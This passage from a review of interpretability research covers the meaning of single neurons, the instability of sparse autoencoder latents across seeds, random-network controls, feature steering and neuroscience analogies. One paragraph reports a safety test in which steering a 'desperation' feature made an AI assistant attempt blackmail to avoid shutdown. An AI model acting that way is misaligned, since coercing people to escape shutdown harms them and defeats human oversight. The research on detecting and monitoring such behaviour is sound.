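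Arora and colleagues did not try to count how many functions each neuron has, so a neuron that controls verb agreement in these sentences could do something unrelated elsewhere. In a second task, the model had to name the capital of the state that contains a given city. The researchers found small sets of neurons for individual steps, such as getting from the city to the state, and could change the model's answer by adjusting them.

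### Judging neurons by their output

A neuron may respond to two unrelated texts because it has the same effect in both. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) gives an example from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One neuron pushes the model towards the word "John" both in texts about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in texts about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatic description of the texts that activate this neuron doesn't mention John.

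Shone and Dunlap looked at what neurons add to the residual stream. They read each neuron's vector with the J-lens, a tool that estimates which words a vector makes the model more likely to produce. In at most about 1 per cent of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once.

This is a narrower claim than saying that 99 per cent of neurons have one meaning. A neuron always adds some multiple of the same vector, so it can't add "John" in one passage and "tax" in another unless the two words lie in opposite directions along that vector. This makes a low count easier to reach than in a test based on inputs. Whether the program and the apostle are one concept depends on the purpose. They are for predicting the next word, but someone using the neuron to monitor a model for hacking would get false alarms from passages about the apostle.

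The lens can make mistakes too. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, explain that it averages measurements from many positions in a text, some noisy enough to corrupt the average. Noise might add a spurious concept or hide a real one, so it isn't clear whether it would raise or lower the 1 per cent figure.

Shone and Dunlap (2026) also tested whether neurons are useful in practice, in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword and similarity searches did, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering a model's behaviour with neurons worked about as well as steering it with trained methods. A neuron can therefore be useful without having a perfectly clean meaning, and using it requires no extra training.

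### Where superposition may remain

Evidence that neurons are readable doesn't rule out superposition elsewhere in the model. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like it in the residual stream, where the need for compression is much greater. In Llama 3.1 8B, all 458,752 neurons write to a residual stream with 4,096 entries, or 112 neurons for every entry. The neurons can't each have a separate entry, so the vectors they write have to overlap.

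Linsefors thinks that superposition in the neurons as well would create too much interference, and that correcting the errors would probably use more resources than the superposition saved. Linsefors also notes that one method for splitting a model's weights into working parts found fewer active parts in the MLP layers than neurons, which would reduce the need for parts to share neurons.

A language model can know more facts than it has neurons without any neuron having unrelated meanings, because each fact can depend on a combination of neurons, and combinations can distinguish far more facts than there are neurons. This weakens an older argument for superposition, which is that models know more facts than they have neurons. Shone and Dunlap found that they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, and that those neurons generally represented concepts related to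 the fact. This is a population code in which the individual neurons are interpretable, and as with concept cells, one neuron can contribute to many facts.

### Smaller shares but larger numbers

Tigges and colleagues' ablation result comes from one model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) tested 23 open models, ranging from 270 million to 35 billion parameters, and measured how many neurons each model had to keep per token for its loss to rise by no more than the same 2.9 per cent.

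In all four families of dense models, which don't divide their neurons into experts, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent. But the total grew 36-fold, so the number needed rose sharply:

| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
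| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

Judged by the share of neurons, larger models look more selective. The number of neurons matters more for a complete explanation of one prediction, because 286,000 neurons are too many to read, even if each is perfectly labelled. Arora and colleagues needed only about 200 because they explained one choice between two verb forms, while the ablation tests have to preserve everything the model predicts.

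The 7.8 per cent figure also leaves out part of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Each layer has a shared expert that is always on, in addition to the experts that the router chooses, and Tigges and colleagues left the shared expert untouched. When inneratom-ai counted the shared experts' neurons too, the share of active neurons kept rose to about 18 per cent. Ranking all the neurons together could reduce that to 12 per cent within the same loss limit.

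The router may also make neurons look more selective than they are. If it sends an expert mostly computer code, then every neuron in that expert will fire most strongly on code. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with k-means instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective, which means much of their apparent selectivity came from the sorting. The result may not apply to Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is.

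### The choice of texts

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, objects that descriptions matter most in unfamiliar situations, where people can't already guess what a model will do. The post asks for tests on nonsense, patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself, the instructions that companies give their models, and jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. A neuron that responds only to Colorado in ordinary web text might do something else in a jailbreak.

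In 2021 Bolukbasi and colleagues found that neurons in the language model BERT seemed to represent one concept when judged by the sentences that activated them most in one data set, and a different concept when judged by those in another. Synthesis tests, in which a model writes new text from a neuron's description, help because they go beyond the original texts. But a model given the description "Colorado" will write about Colorado, so the test is unlikely to reveal that the neuron also responds to something unrelated.

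Independent tests are especially valuable here because several of the researchers have a commercial interest in the results. Cammarata and most or all of Tigges's co-authors work for Goodfire, which sells products based on interpretability, and Shone and Dunlap did their work in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, which sells AI models. Arora and colleagues are at Stanford and Transluce, a non-profit laboratory. The models in these studies have public weights, so outsiders can repeat the measurements, as inneratom-ai did with the ablation test. The inneratom-ai researchers also plan to label neurons themselves to check Cammarata's figure of 90 per cent.

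## Features found by sparse autoencoders

Training the same sparse autoencoder (SAE) from a different seed often gives a substantially different set of latents, and SAEs can find sensible-looking latents in a network with random weights. Both results are evidence against many researchers' hope that a large enough SAE would list the features a model really uses. Some latents reappear reliably, though, and changing them can change a model's behaviour in useful ways.

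### Matching latents between runs

*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compares SAEs trained on the same activations in the same order, with only the seed changed. Latents have no natural order, so latent 12 in one SAE might correspond to latent 30,000 in another. The paper matches latents by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions are the same and 0 when they are at right angles. Random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to right angles, so a cosine of 0.7, or an angle of about 45 degrees, is very unlikely to arise by chance.

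The Hungarian algorithm then gives every latent one partner and makes the total similarity as high as possible. Suppose two tiny SAEs have these cosines:

| First SAE | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.25 |

The best pairing is A–X, B–Y and C–Z, with a total of 1.95. B is slightly closer to X than to Y, but pairing X with A gives a better total. C is paired with Z, which it hardly resembles, so C is an "orphan".

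Paulo and Belrose ran the matching once on the decoder's directions and once on the encoder's, which determine what activates each latent. They counted a latent as shared only if it had the same partner both times, with cosines of at least 0.7. In an SAE with about 131,000 latents, trained on Meta's Llama 3 8B, only 30 per cent were shared between two seeds. In a smaller SAE trained on a smaller model, Pythia 160M, 42 per cent were shared. Even with nine seeds, about 35 per cent of the smaller SAE's latents had no counterpart under any other seed.

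Orphan latents were harder to describe on average, but many made sense. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 out of 1 for predicting when it was active. Its assigned partner in the other SAE responded to single characters inside longer words. A researcher who had only one of the two SAEs could easily have reported the citation latent as a discovery about the model.

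SAEs trained from the same seed can also look more consistent than they are. Another team had matched latents between SAEs trained on neighbouring layers of Google's Gemma 2 models, but Paulo and Belrose learned that all of those SAEs had started from the same seed.

### Unstable latents and shared subspaces

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) measured how often each latent reappears across training runs. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. They defined a latent's stability as the share of the other 95 SAEs that contained a latent whose decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its own. They counted a latent as stable if this share was at least 95 per cent and unstable if it was at most 5 per cent. By this measure, 52 per cent of latents were stable and 10 per cent were unstable. The rule is more lenient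 than Paulo and Belrose's because it compares only decoder directions.

Automatic descriptions of unstable latents mentioned substrings 39 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent for stable latents, whose descriptions were much more likely to mention phrases. Stable latents were also active more than twice as often, so the researchers removed four unstable latents for every stable one when comparing their effects. Removing the unstable latents still did much less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions than removing the stable ones.

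An unstable latent could be noise, or it could be one of many ways to describe something real. Gerasimov and colleagues favour the second explanation for much of the instability. They found that unstable latents tend to lie in a subspace, a flat region with fewer dimensions than the whole space, and that this subspace reappears even when the latents don't.

Two sets of directions can describe the same space without having any direction in common. For example, one person can describe every point on a map by its distances north and east, and another by its distances north-east and north-west. In four dimensions, every direction in one set can be at least 60 degrees from every direction in the other, so a cosine cutoff of 0.7 would find no matches.

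However, the unstable latents' subspace had an effective number of dimensions of about 60 per cent of the total, compared with 80 per cent for stable latents. Two random subspaces of that size would overlap a lot, so overlap alone is weak evidence. Stronger evidence is that a subspace fitted to one run's unstable latents captured another run's unstable latents almost as well as that run's own subspace did.

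The researchers also built artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty pointed in unrelated directions and 20 lay in a single plane. SAEs trained from different seeds recovered the 80 almost every time, but the features in the plane had a reappearance rate of only about 25 per cent. A crowded subspace is therefore enough to cause instability, but the experiment does not show that it causes all the instability in real models.

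In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) suggest where such regions might come from. Language models represent some concepts as continuous shapes, such as a circle for the days of the week. An SAE can cover the circle with latents that each respond to one stretch of it, much as place fields cover a floor. An SAE trained with another seed may divide the circle at different points. Neither set would be wrong, but a researcher who studied the latents one at a time would miss the circle. Bhalla and colleagues therefore look for groups of latents that tend to be active together or to exclude each other.

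### Making latents more stable

The design of the SAE makes a large difference. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several designs on the same layer of GPT-2:

| SAE design | Active latents per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on latent values | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| Learned threshold for each latent | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| Top-k | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

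Here, the designs that reconstructed the activations better were less stable. Longer training helped, but about 8 per cent of the Top-k latents were still unstable after 10 billion tokens. The researchers had more success when they pooled latents from several runs, kept the ones that reappeared most often and briefly trained a new SAE from them. The new SAE was more stable than an ordinary one and reconstructed the activations almost as well.

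Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, tried a simpler method, adding a penalty on the squared size of the SAE's weights. On a small language model, the share of live latents that reappeared across three seeds rose from under 2 per cent to about 35 per cent.

The penalty also made about 90 per cent of the latents inactive, leaving 1,699 of 16,384 in one SAE. The number of shared latents therefore rose only from about 330 (2 per cent of 16,384) to about 590 (35 per cent of 1,699), and most of the increase in the percentage came from removing the others. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that an ordinary SAE with about 1,500 latents would learn similar features, but they didn't train one to check.

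### Whether matching latents do the same thing

Two latents can point in the same direction but be active on different inputs. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, therefore compared what happens when researchers remove them. Using two image models, Li removed a latent, recorded how the model's output changed, and then did the same with its match from another seed. A pair passed if

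$$\frac{\sum\|\delta_{\text{match}} - \delta\|^2}{\sum\|\delta\|^2} \le 0.25$$

where δ is the change from removing the original latent and δ_match is the change from removing its match. The sums run over a set of test images.

Between 12 and 70 per cent of pairs passed, depending on the model, layer and dictionary size. No pairs passed when Li shuffled the matches or gave the second SAE random directions that training couldn't change. Some latents therefore have real counterparts.

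Li's analysis also shows that a cosine of 0.7 is a generous cutoff. The same error, measured where the SAE reads the model instead of at the output, equals

$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$$

where *c* is the cosine of the two directions, ρ is how closely the latents' activity agrees across inputs, and *r* is the second latent's overall strength relative to the first. Even with perfect agreement about when to be active (ρ = 1), a pair with a cosine of 0.7 has an error of at least 0.51, about twice the limit. Latents can match by the usual rule and still add noticeably different things to the model. A much stricter rule, with a cutoff of 0.96 for decoder directions and 0.71 for encoder directions, correctly predicted the result of the removal test for at least 96.6 per cent of pairs in each setting.

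### SAEs on random networks

Researchers often judge latents by interpretability scores, which measure how well automatic descriptions predict when the latents are active. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) tested these scores by training SAEs on Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights as a null model.

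The scores for the trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model but differed more clearly in small models. As a further control, the researchers kept the trained weights but replaced every word's input with new noise each time the word occurred, and the scores fell almost to chance.

That control suggests why random networks do so well. A word normally enters the network as the same vector each time, and even random weights process it consistently, so an SAE can learn a latent for the word even though the network has learned nothing. Similarly, spatial cells appeared in untrained image networks because the pictures already contained the structure.

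Heap and colleagues also found a difference that the scores didn't reflect. In the trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider variety of words, as one would expect of more abstract features. In the random models, latents mostly stayed tied to one or a few words. The result therefore shows only that a good average score isn't enough evidence that an SAE has found something the model learned. SAEs may still find such things in trained models.

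Stability distinguishes trained models from random ones better than the scores of automatic descriptions do. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply, but automatic descriptions could still score well.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised part of the SAE instead of the language model. They gave each latent a random starting direction and kept it within about 37 degrees of that direction during training. These SAEs scored 0.88 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for ordinary ones, and worked about as well for editing facts in a model.

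Training can still change a direction substantially within thirty-seven degrees, so these SAEs are not fully random. When the researchers fixed the directions completely, the score for editing facts fell from 0.72–0.74 to 0.57–0.62. Learned directions therefore seem to matter, but the usual tests are poor at measuring how much.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial data with 3,200 known features. In the simplest version, one popular design explained 67 per cent of the variance but recovered only three of the features, while a Top-k SAE recovered 99.9 per cent of them. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, the Top-k SAE recovered 43 per cent, while three other designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent.

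### The dead salmon

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis showed apparent responses in parts of its brain. The scanner divides the brain into thousands of small volumes, and the researchers had tested each one without correcting for the number of tests. With a 5 per cent false-positive rate, 10,000 tests on a dead brain would produce about 500 apparent responses.

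*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that AI research has a similar problem, since many of its methods produce plausible explanations of random networks. Correcting for the number of tests removes only the easiest cases, because a random network preserves some information about its input, and the information researchers find there isn't always a chance result.

The proposed remedy is to run the whole analysis on *B* randomised networks as well and calculate

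$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random networks that score at least as high}}{B + 1}$$

If three of 100 random networks match or beat the trained one, *p* is 4/101, or about 0.04. The paper applies this test to classifiers that predict the sentiment of film reviews from the activations of BERT, an older language model. The classifiers did better than guessing at every layer, but the test could not distinguish the trained BERT from random versions of it at any layer. For parts of speech, it could distinguish them only at the middle layers.

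The test would take a lot of compute for SAEs, because reaching a *p* of 0.05 requires at least 19 random networks, each with its own SAE. It also gives no way to choose between two different dictionaries that both pass. The paper calls this the deeper problem and recommends reporting the whole range of explanations that fit instead of picking one.

### Splitting, absorption and dictionary size

A latent in a small SAE can split into several narrower ones in a larger SAE. For example, in *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found one latent for words starting with a capital "L" and another for words starting with a lowercase "l". Such splitting may be harmless, because a researcher can recognise both latents and use them together.

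Absorption is harder to notice. In an SAE for Gemma 2 2B, one latent seemed to detect words that start with "S" and was active on most of them, but not on "short". Another latent responded to "short" and had absorbed the information about its first letter. When the researchers removed the first-letter part of that latent's direction, the latent no longer significantly affected the model's answer about the first letter.

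The sparsity penalty encourages this. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" are perpendicular directions, and the model adds one unit of each. An SAE with a separate latent for each direction has a penalty of 2 (before multiplying by λ). If the "short" latent instead points diagonally between the two directions, it can reproduce the same activation alone with a value of √2, which lowers the penalty to about 1.41. The reconstruction is equally good, but the "starts with S" latent no longer fires on "short".

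Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. The passages that activate a latent most strongly won't reveal absorption, because they never include the cases where the latent should have been active but wasn't. A latent that seemed to detect deception could likewise fail to activate on some deceptive passages.

Making the dictionary larger doesn't solve the problem. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) define a canonical set of features as one that is unique, complete and made of features that can't be divided further. When they added latents from larger SAEs to smaller ones, the reconstruction often improved, which means the smaller SAE had missed something. For example, an SAE with 1,536 latents had one for the phrase "make sure", but an SAE half its size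 had nothing similar.

Larger SAEs also combine features that smaller ones keep separate. An SAE could describe three colours and three shapes with six latents, two of them active at a time. With nine latents, it could have one for each combination, such as "blue square", and only one would be active at a time. The sparsity penalty therefore favours the combinations, even if the model represents colour and shape separately.

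To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the directions of the first one's latents. It split an "Einstein" latent into parts for science, fame, Germany and words starting with a capital "E". The parts explained only 55 per cent of the variation in the directions. Leask and colleagues found no SAE size that gave a canonical set of latents, because small SAEs missed some features and the latents in large ones could often be split further.

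### Steering with latents

Steering means strengthening or suppressing a latent while the model runs. In one example from *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a model unexpectedly mixed Chinese into an English answer, and suppressing a Chinese-language latent fixed it. In another, strengthening a latent for classical Chinese changed the style of a story. These are selected examples, so they show that steering can work but not how often it does.

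*Strengthening Target-Language Features* (2026) reports that strengthening about three latents associated with a language improved results on multilingual tasks. In simple controls, rescaling the model's activations had almost no effect, and steering individual entries of the activation vector helped much less than strengthening the latents. The benefit varied between tasks, and the tests covered only two models.

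The text that activates a latent is a poor guide to what steering it will do. Goel, Kauvar and Turner showed this in *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior*, a preliminary research note Anthropic published in May 2026. They used a relative of the SAE that links features across layers. When they asked a model the colour of grass, two features for "green" were active. Suppressing one changed the answer to "Red", but suppressing the other did nothing.

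The two features connected to different later features. The one that mattered led to features for naming colours, including one for saying "green", while the other led to features for the numerical colour codes that web designers use. When the researchers asked the model for the code for green, suppressing this second feature changed the answer to the code for blue.

They then tested whether such connections help predict the effect of steering. They collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, one feature changed the model's answer, and Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features by how likely each was to be that one. A score of 0 means it always ranked the right feature first, and random guessing would average 0.5.

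| Information about each feature | Average rank score |
|---|---|
| Text that activates it most | 0.457 |
| That text and the words it directly promotes | 0.446 |
| That text and its downstream connections | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Using the activating text was barely better than guessing. Downstream connections helped, but even the best score was far from reliable, and ten groups is a small sample. The researchers also deliberately chose difficult groups, so activating text may well do better on ordinary features.

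The connections were also useful in a safety test, where an AI assistant could avoid a shutdown by blackmailing someone. Several features seemed to be about desperation, but only one connected to features for acting on it. Strengthening that one made Claude Haiku 4.5 attempt blackmail, and strengthening the others did not.

More stable latents may also be easier to steer, but the evidence is weak. Jedryszek and Crook report that their weight penalty raised the steering success rate from 6.3 to 13.0 per cent. However, they counted only latents with a valid description. All 300 sampled latents had one without the penalty, but only 185 of 300 did with it. If steering had failed for all of the other 115, the success rate with the penalty would be 8.0 per cent, and the difference from 6.3 per cent could easily be due to chance.

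Steering a single latent may also be the wrong approach when a concept is spread over several latents. Bhalla and colleagues argue that pushing along one latent's direction can move the activations off a curved shape, such as the circle formed by the weekdays. Moving from the average activation for "Wednesday" to the one for "Thursday" changed the model's predictions smoothly. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports better steering when researchers include latents similar to those they first selected, which fits this explanation.

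### Useful without being unique

Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE's latents are a "pragmatically useful decomposition" and not a complete list of what the model uses. Leask and colleagues similarly advise researchers to try several dictionary sizes and choose the one that suits the task. This defence is reasonable because if suppressing a latent stops a model from mixing languages, including on new prompts, it doesn't matter much that training the SAE with another seed would have produced a different latent for this purpose.

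Some conclusions may also be more stable than the latents behind them. *PhysSAE* (2026) studies networks that solve physics equations. SAEs trained from different seeds had quite different latents, with an average cosine of about 0.35 after matching, but a measure of causal localisation was stable across different physics networks. The two results are not directly comparable, because the second compares different networks rather than SAEs of the same network.

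The defence doesn't cover uses that require a complete list of a model's features. Some researchers hoped to use such a list to verify that a model would never lie. An auditor who finds no latent for deception in one SAE has learned little, because training with another seed or a larger dictionary might have produced one. Barez and colleagues recommend reporting how many latents reappear across seeds, along with the reconstruction error. This takes more compute because it requires training several SAEs instead of one.

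## Which tests and which errors carry over to AI

To claim that an AI feature is a real unit and not just a useful one, researchers have to ask what they would ask about a proposed cell type. These are the best available answers for the seven brain cases and the two from AI:

| Category | Separate from its neighbours? | Beats a null model? | Reappears in another individual? | Independent measurements agree? | Does the system use it? |
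|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple and complex cells | No gap found | No | Yes | Yes, but they would on a continuum too | Unclear |
| Concept cells | Unclear | Yes, for invariance | Similar cells in many patients | A few also respond to names | Unknown |
| Place cells | Unclear | Not by the usual criteria | Yes | Defined by activity alone | Probably |
| Neurons tuned to task variables | In 3 of about 20 mouse regions | In the same 3 | One group, in rats | One group matches its wiring | Only correlational evidence |
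| Retinal ganglion cell types | Mostly | About half, by spacing | Yes, even in another rodent | Often | Probably |
| Cortical types by gene expression | Families yes, many finer types no | No test against a continuum | Families yes | Families yes | A few finer types have different roles |
| Fly types by wiring | The rule doesn't require it | No such test | About two thirds of the first list | Gene labels support the sex-specific types | The maps can't show it |
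| AI neurons | Mostly, at strong activations | Yes, against rotated layers | Little evidence | Descriptions predict activity on new text | Yes, in some tasks |
| SAE latents | Many split or merge with dictionary size | Often not, by description scores | From under 2 to 81 per cent, depending on design and rule | Sometimes | Sometimes |

Finding the same categories in different animals, or with different measurements, does little to show that they are separate types. The labels "simple" and "complex" for cells reappear in cats, monkeys and mice, and several measurements agree on them, but nobody has found a gap between the two groups. A continuum can reappear in every animal too, so latents that reappear under every random seed could also be divisions of something continuous.

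The retina has the strongest row, mainly because researchers could check its cell types against the cells' spacing, which they hadn't used to define the types. AI features do best on use, largely because switching off part of a model is so easy, so this result doesn't make them better established than cell types.

### What stands in for genes, wiring and other animals

| Test | What it needs in a brain | What stands in for it in a model | Where the match breaks |
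|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between groups | Recordings that include quiet cells | Every neuron's activation on any text | Researchers still choose the texts |
| Null model | Shuffled or simulated cells | The same network with random weights | It tests the effect of training, not whether there are gaps |
| Reappearance | Another animal | A model trained from another seed | Nothing lines up the neurons of two models |
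| Agreement with wiring | A connectome | The weights | Nearly everything can affect everything later |
| Agreement with development | Cell lineages, young animals | Checkpoints, which are copies saved during training | Neurons have no ancestry |
| Agreement with genes or spacing | Gene expression, cell positions | Nothing | |
| Use | Silencing, lesions | Ablation, or retraining without the unit | The rest of the model can hide the damage |

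The clearest advantage of models over brains is in recording. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) points out that researchers can record the response of every neuron in a model to as many stimuli as they like. Models therefore have no equivalent of the quiet cells that electrodes miss in the hippocampus.

An AI model's weights are a complete connectome, without the missed synapses of the fly maps, but they are harder to interpret. Most pairs of neurons in a fly don't touch, so a connection is informative. *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning* (2021) points out that many of biologists' classic methods for finding recurring wiring patterns assume very sparse networks, and AI models aren't sparse. A neuron's incoming weights also aren't independent of its activity. They help determine when it is active, so we should expect the two to agree. Its outgoing weights are a better check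 because they don't affect when it is active.

Checkpoints let researchers watch a model neuron acquire its responses, as Cammarata did with the "diy" neuron. Fly researchers could also group neurons by the stem cell that produced them. There is no equivalent grouping for the neurons in one layer of a model, because they typically all start as random numbers from the same distribution.

The AI equivalent of checking a second animal is checking a second model, which is easy to confuse with training a second SAE on the same model. Two SAEs trained on one model from different seeds are like two anatomists sorting the same brain. Disagreement between them shows that the method is unstable, but agreement doesn't show that a feature would reappear in another model. The second model's neurons come in a different order and have no positions to align, so researchers have to match units by their activity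 on the same texts. Neuroscientists haven't settled on one way to do this. *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026), an account of a neuroscience conference, describes a tutorial in which Alex Williams of New York University taught that no method of comparing neural signals is best in all cases.

### Why single neurons may mean more in brains

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) notes that artificial neural networks don't naturally divide into the parts their designers gave them. Brains may divide naturally into their parts more than one would expect. *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* (Whittington and Dorrell, 2026) argues that a few simple biological facts make the tuning of single neurons informative, including that firing rates can't be negative and that spikes use energy.

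Suppose two neurons carry two independent quantities, *x* and *y*, each spread evenly between −1 and 1. If each neuron carries one quantity, it needs a baseline of 1 to keep its firing rate from going negative, so the two rates average 2 in total. If the neurons instead carry (*x* + *y*)/√2 and (*x* − *y*)/√2, each needs a baseline of √2, and the total averages 2.83. The mixed code carries the same information but uses 41 per cent more spikes, so a brain that saves energy should give each quantity its own neuron.

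Which code is more efficient depends on the combinations of *x* and *y* the animal encounters. If *x* and *y* are never extreme at the same time, so that |*x*| + |*y*| never exceeds 1, the mixed code needs baselines of only 0.71 and becomes the more efficient one.

Language models share only some of these constraints. The gated neurons in most current models can be strongly negative, and a large activation uses no more electricity than a small one. An SAE does penalize activity, but only in the researcher's description of the model, not in the model itself. Tidy latents are therefore weaker evidence about a model than tidy tuning is about a brain. Whittington and Dorrell admit that their thesis is far from substantiated, particularly for vision, where nobody knows the brain's algorithm.

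### Errors that recur

The spike threshold helped produce the two peaks in the distribution of simple and complex cells, and an SAE with a learned threshold for each latent can have a similar effect. If the threshold is 2, inputs of 1.9 and 2.1 come out as 0 and 2.1. The latent's values then have a gap between 0 and 2, even if the model's own activations have none. A test of whether a feature is simply on or off should therefore use the values before the threshold.

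Relying on selected stimuli is as much of a problem for latents as it was for concept cells. If a latent is active on 10,000 passages and researchers name it after the 20 that activate it most strongly, they have used 0.2 per cent of the evidence, all from the top of the range. Sampling passages from the whole range would help, as would checking for passages that fit the label but don't activate the latent.

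Some units in untrained networks met the criteria for place cells, and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on language models with random weights earned good description scores. Claims about place cells in networks and about SAE features therefore both need a random-weight control.

A single SAE carries the same risk of over-splitting as the first list of fly cell types, which came from one brain. The researcher also chooses the number of latents in advance, so a dictionary with 131,000 latents will produce up to 131,000 candidate features for almost any model.

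The last error is to assume that a system uses whatever an experimenter can decode from it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of human vision in which researchers could decode an object's category from much of the visual system, but only some of those signals predicted how people categorised the object. It also cites work on language models that encoded grammatical properties their task didn't require. The accuracy with which a classifier decodes a property from a model is therefore a poor guide to whether the model's behaviour depends on that property.

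### Silencing, lesions and self-repair

One way to test whether a system uses a part is to remove the part and look for damage, but experiments on songbirds show that the damage can be misleading.

*Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (Otchy, Wolff and colleagues, 2015) describes experiments on Nif, a small area of the zebra finch brain that excites HVC, the area thought to generate the timing of song. When the researchers destroyed Nif in five birds, the birds' songs were close to normal as soon as they resumed singing two days later. They hadn't sung in the meantime, so they couldn't have relearned the song by practising. Injecting Nif with a drug that silences neurons had a much larger effect. Within about 20 minutes the birds were singing, but their songs had broken down into variable, unstructured sounds like those of a young bird. By the usual reasoning, this disruption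 would mean that Nif helps to produce song.

In four birds, the researchers recorded from HVC while destroying Nif on the same side. HVC's activity dropped at once, then returned to its old pattern over the next few days. The explanation appears to be that the sudden loss of input disrupted the function of HVC itself, which then readjusted. Otchy and colleagues call an area like Nif permissive for song, because singing needs its activity at that moment but gets no essential information from it. An instructive area supplies information that the behaviour can't get elsewhere.

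They found the same discrepancy in rats trained to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. One rat performed badly while part of its motor cortex was silenced, but performed as well as before ten days after permanently losing that part.

But recovery doesn't prove that an area was merely permissive. In *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits*, mice had to detect a visual stimulus. When researchers silenced the primary visual cortex on only some trials, the mice failed those trials. When the silencing lasted for whole sessions, they recovered within one or two days, but they failed again when the researchers went back to silencing only some trials. They had found another way to do the task, which they used only when the cortex was silenced for the whole session. Backups can also hide a function completely. *Methods matter* describes two areas that can each trigger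 rapid eye movements in monkeys. Destroying either one causes a temporary deficit, while destroying both causes a lasting one.

Language models also compensate for lost components, and they do so immediately. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that when they ablated one attention layer, another compensated. Attention layers move information between tokens, and each contains several heads that work in parallel. Rushing and Nanda (2024) measured the effect for single heads in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*. They replaced a head's output with its output on unrelated text and recorded the change in the model's score for the correct next token. If the head had been adding 0.5 to that score and the score fell by only 0.2, the rest of the model had repaired 0.3. This self-repair was common in later layers but incomplete, and it varied greatly from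 token to token, with the replacement sometimes even improving the prediction.

Part of this repair needs no backup. Before producing its output, a model divides the residual stream by a measure of the stream's size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything else comes out larger. If the correct token's score is 15, an increase of 2 per cent adds 0.3, which offsets most of a 0.5 loss from removing the head. Rushing and Nanda attribute perhaps 30 per cent of self-repair to this step and think self-repair is unlikely to have a single explanation.

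Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, disagree. They studied four models that judged whether statements were true or false. In each, one or two neurons were responsible for more than half of the effect on the answer. Other units opposed those neurons all along, in proportion to the strength of their signal. Such a unit's contribution to the correct answer is

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

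where λ is 1 in the intact model, 0 when the main neurons' signal is neutral and −1 when it has the value for the opposite answer. Suppose "own" is 1 and γ is −3. The unit contributes −2 in the intact model and +1 once the signal has gone. It looks like a backup that has switched on, but it followed the same rule throughout.

Of the 81 units that the main neurons could affect, 68 had a clear slope of this kind. Fifty-two were counterweights like the one above, and the other 16 reinforced the signal. The idea fits an earlier result from *Copy Suppression* (2023), which traced 39 per cent of the self-repair in one task to two heads that suppress the answer. But Ahmad and colleagues tested one main task and chose units whose weights pointed to words about truth or falsehood, so other kinds of self-repair may work differently.

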